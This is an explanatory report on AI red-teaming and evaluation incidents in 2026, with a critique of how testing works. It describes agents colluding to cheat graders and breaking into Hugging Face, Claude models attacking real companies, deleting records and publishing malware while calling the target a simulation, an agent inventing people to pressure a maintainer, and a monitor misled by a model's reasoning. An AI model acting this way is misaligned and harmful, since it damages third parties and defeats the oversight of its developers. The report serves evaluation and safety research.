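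OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's investigator, put the number of agents using the message board at about 1,200. Within four hours, these agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheated answers.

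For many agents, breaking into Hugging Face did nothing to raise their scores, because they already had the right answer. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

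OpenAI's staff also made mistakes. One team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp its significance. The company also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about this incident.

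In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. How a stripped-down model behaves in an evaluation is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see the same behaviour. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

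OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. The company later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

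All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
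| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

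In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It pointed out that the models had been given false information about the internet connection. After further experiments, Anthropic now also attributes the behaviour to the models interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing and pursuing the task recklessly.

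The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also reran parts of the internal research model's attack. The model had originally decided to stop, but in the reruns it usually continued, so that decision may have been luck.

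Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious, partly because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

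OpenAI (2026) reported that during an Irregular exercise, one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. That model had also been told that it had no internet access. Developers hire outside firms partly to get a second opinion, but when two developers use the same firm, one configuration error can affect both.

AISI deliberately gave models internet access and let them download tools, because it wanted to know what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the totals are a weak basis for comparing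 the two models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Others overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

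AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and evaluators will have to justify internet access instead of having it by default.

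## Criticism: narrow scope, unverifiable results and the limits of testing

The people who ran the July 2026 evaluations wanted to measure hacking ability, but their most important finding was something they hadn't set out to test. Outside researchers had already argued that AI red teaming mostly finds what its organisers thought to look for, that people outside the companies can rarely check the results, and that readers infer too much from a clean result.

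### Which harms get tested

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly documented exercises. They were tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and a model from Google's DeepMind, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. All were called red teaming, but they had little in common. Some organisers ran a single round and others ran several. Some exercises focused on one danger, such as threats to national security, but in more of them testers looked for harmful behaviour in general.

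In Anthropic's early exercise with crowdworkers, an open brief sometimes produced repetition rather than variety, because testers who were short of time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to provoke. Harms that take longer to elicit may have received no attention.

Feffer and colleagues describe the claim that red teaming can answer every worry about AI as "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Much of their concern is about regulation. If a law requires "red teaming" without defining it, a company could comply with anything from an afternoon of chatbot prompts to six months of expert work. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer, including which version of the model they tested, against what threat, with what resources, and who has to fix the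 problems. Knowing that Microsoft's team completed more than 100 operations in 2025 isn't enough to answer any of these questions.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define bad behaviour by a model and whose interests the testing protects. Their 2025 report for the research institute Data & Society, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. Members of the public at such events can test only what companies have already built and have no say in systems still under development.

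Singh and colleagues also object that most red teaming of generative AI consists of writing prompts. Military and security red teams have traditionally examined the organisation as well, including routines that its staff no longer question. OpenAI's July incident supports this criticism, since staff had missed the significance of an early warning sign, a weakness that no prompt would have exposed.

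CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached similar conclusions after a workshop in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. A company that plans an exercise is predicting what its model will do in the world, and that prediction shapes whom it recruits, what they try, and what it does with the findings. CSET doesn't think this subjectivity is necessarily bad, but a wrong prediction leaves a blind spot.

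CSET also criticises testing models in isolation. How much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model, and the network they attack. Testers with only the model can imitate the hacker's skill and way of using it, but they learn little about how the network affects the result.

These criticisms don't apply equally to the four companies. Google defines red teaming precisely and its team attacks finished products, so its main weakness is that it leaves out some harms, such as a chatbot's bad reply to a distressed user. OpenAI's definitions are the loosest. The problem of testing models in isolation mostly affects OpenAI's expert campaigns and Anthropic's capability evaluations.

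The companies reply that red teaming is one tool among several. Google lists it alongside penetration testing and security audits, and OpenAI presented its Network as a complement to third-party audits. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm a system could do in actual use, and then look for the weakness that would allow it. That weakness may lie outside the model, in ordinary software, as with the outdated video component. This advice addresses much of the complaint about testing models in isolation, but the developer still decides which harms to start with.

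### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral revealed that it had entered some of Anthropic's business systems without attacking a Claude model. Former members of DOGE, the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency, founded the company, which sells AI security tools. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. Cathedral says the agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours.

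Anthropic confirms that the researchers reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It says they saw some business contact details and basic account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. It says they first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the part that worked. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day.

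The two companies disagree about how serious this was. In its draft report, Cathedral says the weakness should be "a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the rules of the bug bounty programme it was working under by failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

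Both sides have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. The opinion of Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, is more useful. He reviewed the draft at the *Washington Post*'s invitation and, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered outside software a difficult risk for any company to manage, but thought Anthropic could have done better.

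Making Claude impossible to jailbreak would not have prevented any of this. A Google-style exercise, which starts from the attacker's goal, would have a better chance of finding such a route. But Google's rules allow its testers to target only systems that Alphabet fully owns and manages, so they too would probably have had to stop at the supplier's software.

### Confidentiality and outside checks

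Anthropic could at least dispute Cathedral's account in public. When a company recruits the testers itself, the public often hears only what the company agrees to release. Members of OpenAI's Network work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely, though members can still publish their other research. OpenAI chooses which red-teaming findings to publish, and says it has released many in system cards and blog posts.

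The organisations that assess OpenAI's models before release sign similar agreements. In one contract, which OpenAI published excerpts from in November 2025, an assessor may publish non-commercial research based on its work if the research reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing first. Confidential information includes the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models and anything the assessor discovered by using them.

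Under these terms, an assessor that finds a serious flaw a week before launch can't warn the public unless OpenAI agrees. Under another, more permissive excerpt, researchers may publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without approval, and confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets. This helps if the flaw is still there after launch, but it does little to show whether OpenAI knew about the flaw beforehand.

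OpenAI says the agreements let it share information it would otherwise keep private. It reviews publications to protect that information and check the facts, and it cites reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says compensation never depends on the results.

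That commitment rules out the crudest conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because an assessor who wants to examine the next model needs OpenAI to invite it back. Readers also can't tell from the published reports whether OpenAI refused to approve other reports, or what changed during the review.

CSET accepts that publishing test details can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Feffer and colleagues found specific examples of harmful behaviour in the public record for only three of their six cases, although Anthropic had released a full set of 38,961 attacks from its crowdworkers. Summary figures are less risky to publish. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, independent audits and funded access for academic researchers. Google, whose red team publishes no counts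 or success rates, could presumably release some without helping attackers.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself reveal problems. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth 2026 incident while gathering material to share with METR. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Investigators may not know which records to ask for, so they need to be able to talk to employees.

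Outside organisations check some of OpenAI's judgements. According to OpenAI, those that tested GPT-5's hacking and biology capabilities used versions of the model both with and without safeguards. Such tests are better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, especially when they show that a model can do something dangerous, because no number of failed break-ins would prove that a model can't break in.

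### What a clean result proves

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't guarantee that it has none. A test that finds no weaknesses is stronger evidence when the testers ran more trials and those trials more closely resembled real use.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and testers run *n* independent trials representative of real use. Their chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for 1,000 trials falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that handles a million similar requests would fail about 3,000 times. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

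GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has that chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has a 1 − 0.9995ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

Testers who made 1,000 attempts against this system would see no successes about 61% of the time, and could then truthfully report that it had resisted every attack.

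Real attackers don't fit these assumptions. They look for whichever input works rather than sending a representative sample of requests. A flaw triggered by only one odd phrase might never appear in random trials, yet someone who knows the phrase could trigger it every time. Their attempts also aren't independent, because a person can study each failure and revise the attack, as GPT-Red does, and anyone who finds a working attack can share it. The 39% figure may therefore be far too low for a skilled attacker, though it is probably too high for someone who keeps pasting in the same failed prompt. The company may also block that person's account long before the thousandth attempt.

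Tests are also weaker when the attacks are not independent of each other. If a program generates 1,000 variations on one prompt, they may all fail for the same reason, and the testers will learn much less than they would from 1,000 different attacks.

Testers can learn more from a clean result by running the same test on a model that is likely to fail it. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. This makes the production models' clean result more informative, because it shows that the test could detect the behaviour in at least one model. CSET suggests a similar comparison for safeguards, in which testers attack the model both with and without them.

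### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also holds only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Results that Anthropic published in September 2026 cast doubt on this. In the company's replica of the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 did. These included faking an identity, planting malicious software and breaking into someone else's system.

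The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved well if they had believed the people and systems were real, in which case the replica makes them look more dangerous than they are. Some features of the test may have revealed the simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that a language model had written and that read that way. Anthropic's automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

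More worryingly, a model may call its surroundings simulated because this gives it an excuse to finish the task. Mythos 5 had repeatedly made this claim while attacking real systems. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise evidence from that attack as signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them each piece without what had come before. Anthropic found less of this biased reasoning in the newer models, but still some. It also suspects that training models largely in simulations may make them more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

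Tests on the replica can't establish which explanation is right for the newer models, because how they behave when they correctly identify a simulation doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for one. Anthropic warns that recognising an evaluation may instead lead a model to behave better, which would make a clean result misleading however many trials the testers ran.

A model's stated beliefs can also mislead the grader. Anthropic ran an internal monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the record of Mythos 5's real attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A test scored by such a monitor could therefore record a serious failure as a pass.

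### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft don't claim that red teaming can prove a system safe. They aim to make an attack take more resources than it's worth. This principle comes from computer security, which assumes that every system has weaknesses because people make mistakes and attackers are persistent. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, in which each fix forces the next attacker to look for a harder flaw.

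By this standard, the most useful thing a red team could publish is how much time, skill and money a successful attack required, and whether those amounts rose after the flaws were fixed. Raising them makes sense against fraudsters, who usually move on when a theft stops paying. It offers less protection against a government that wants a rival's secrets or someone who wants to release a pathogen, because neither is trying to make a profit.
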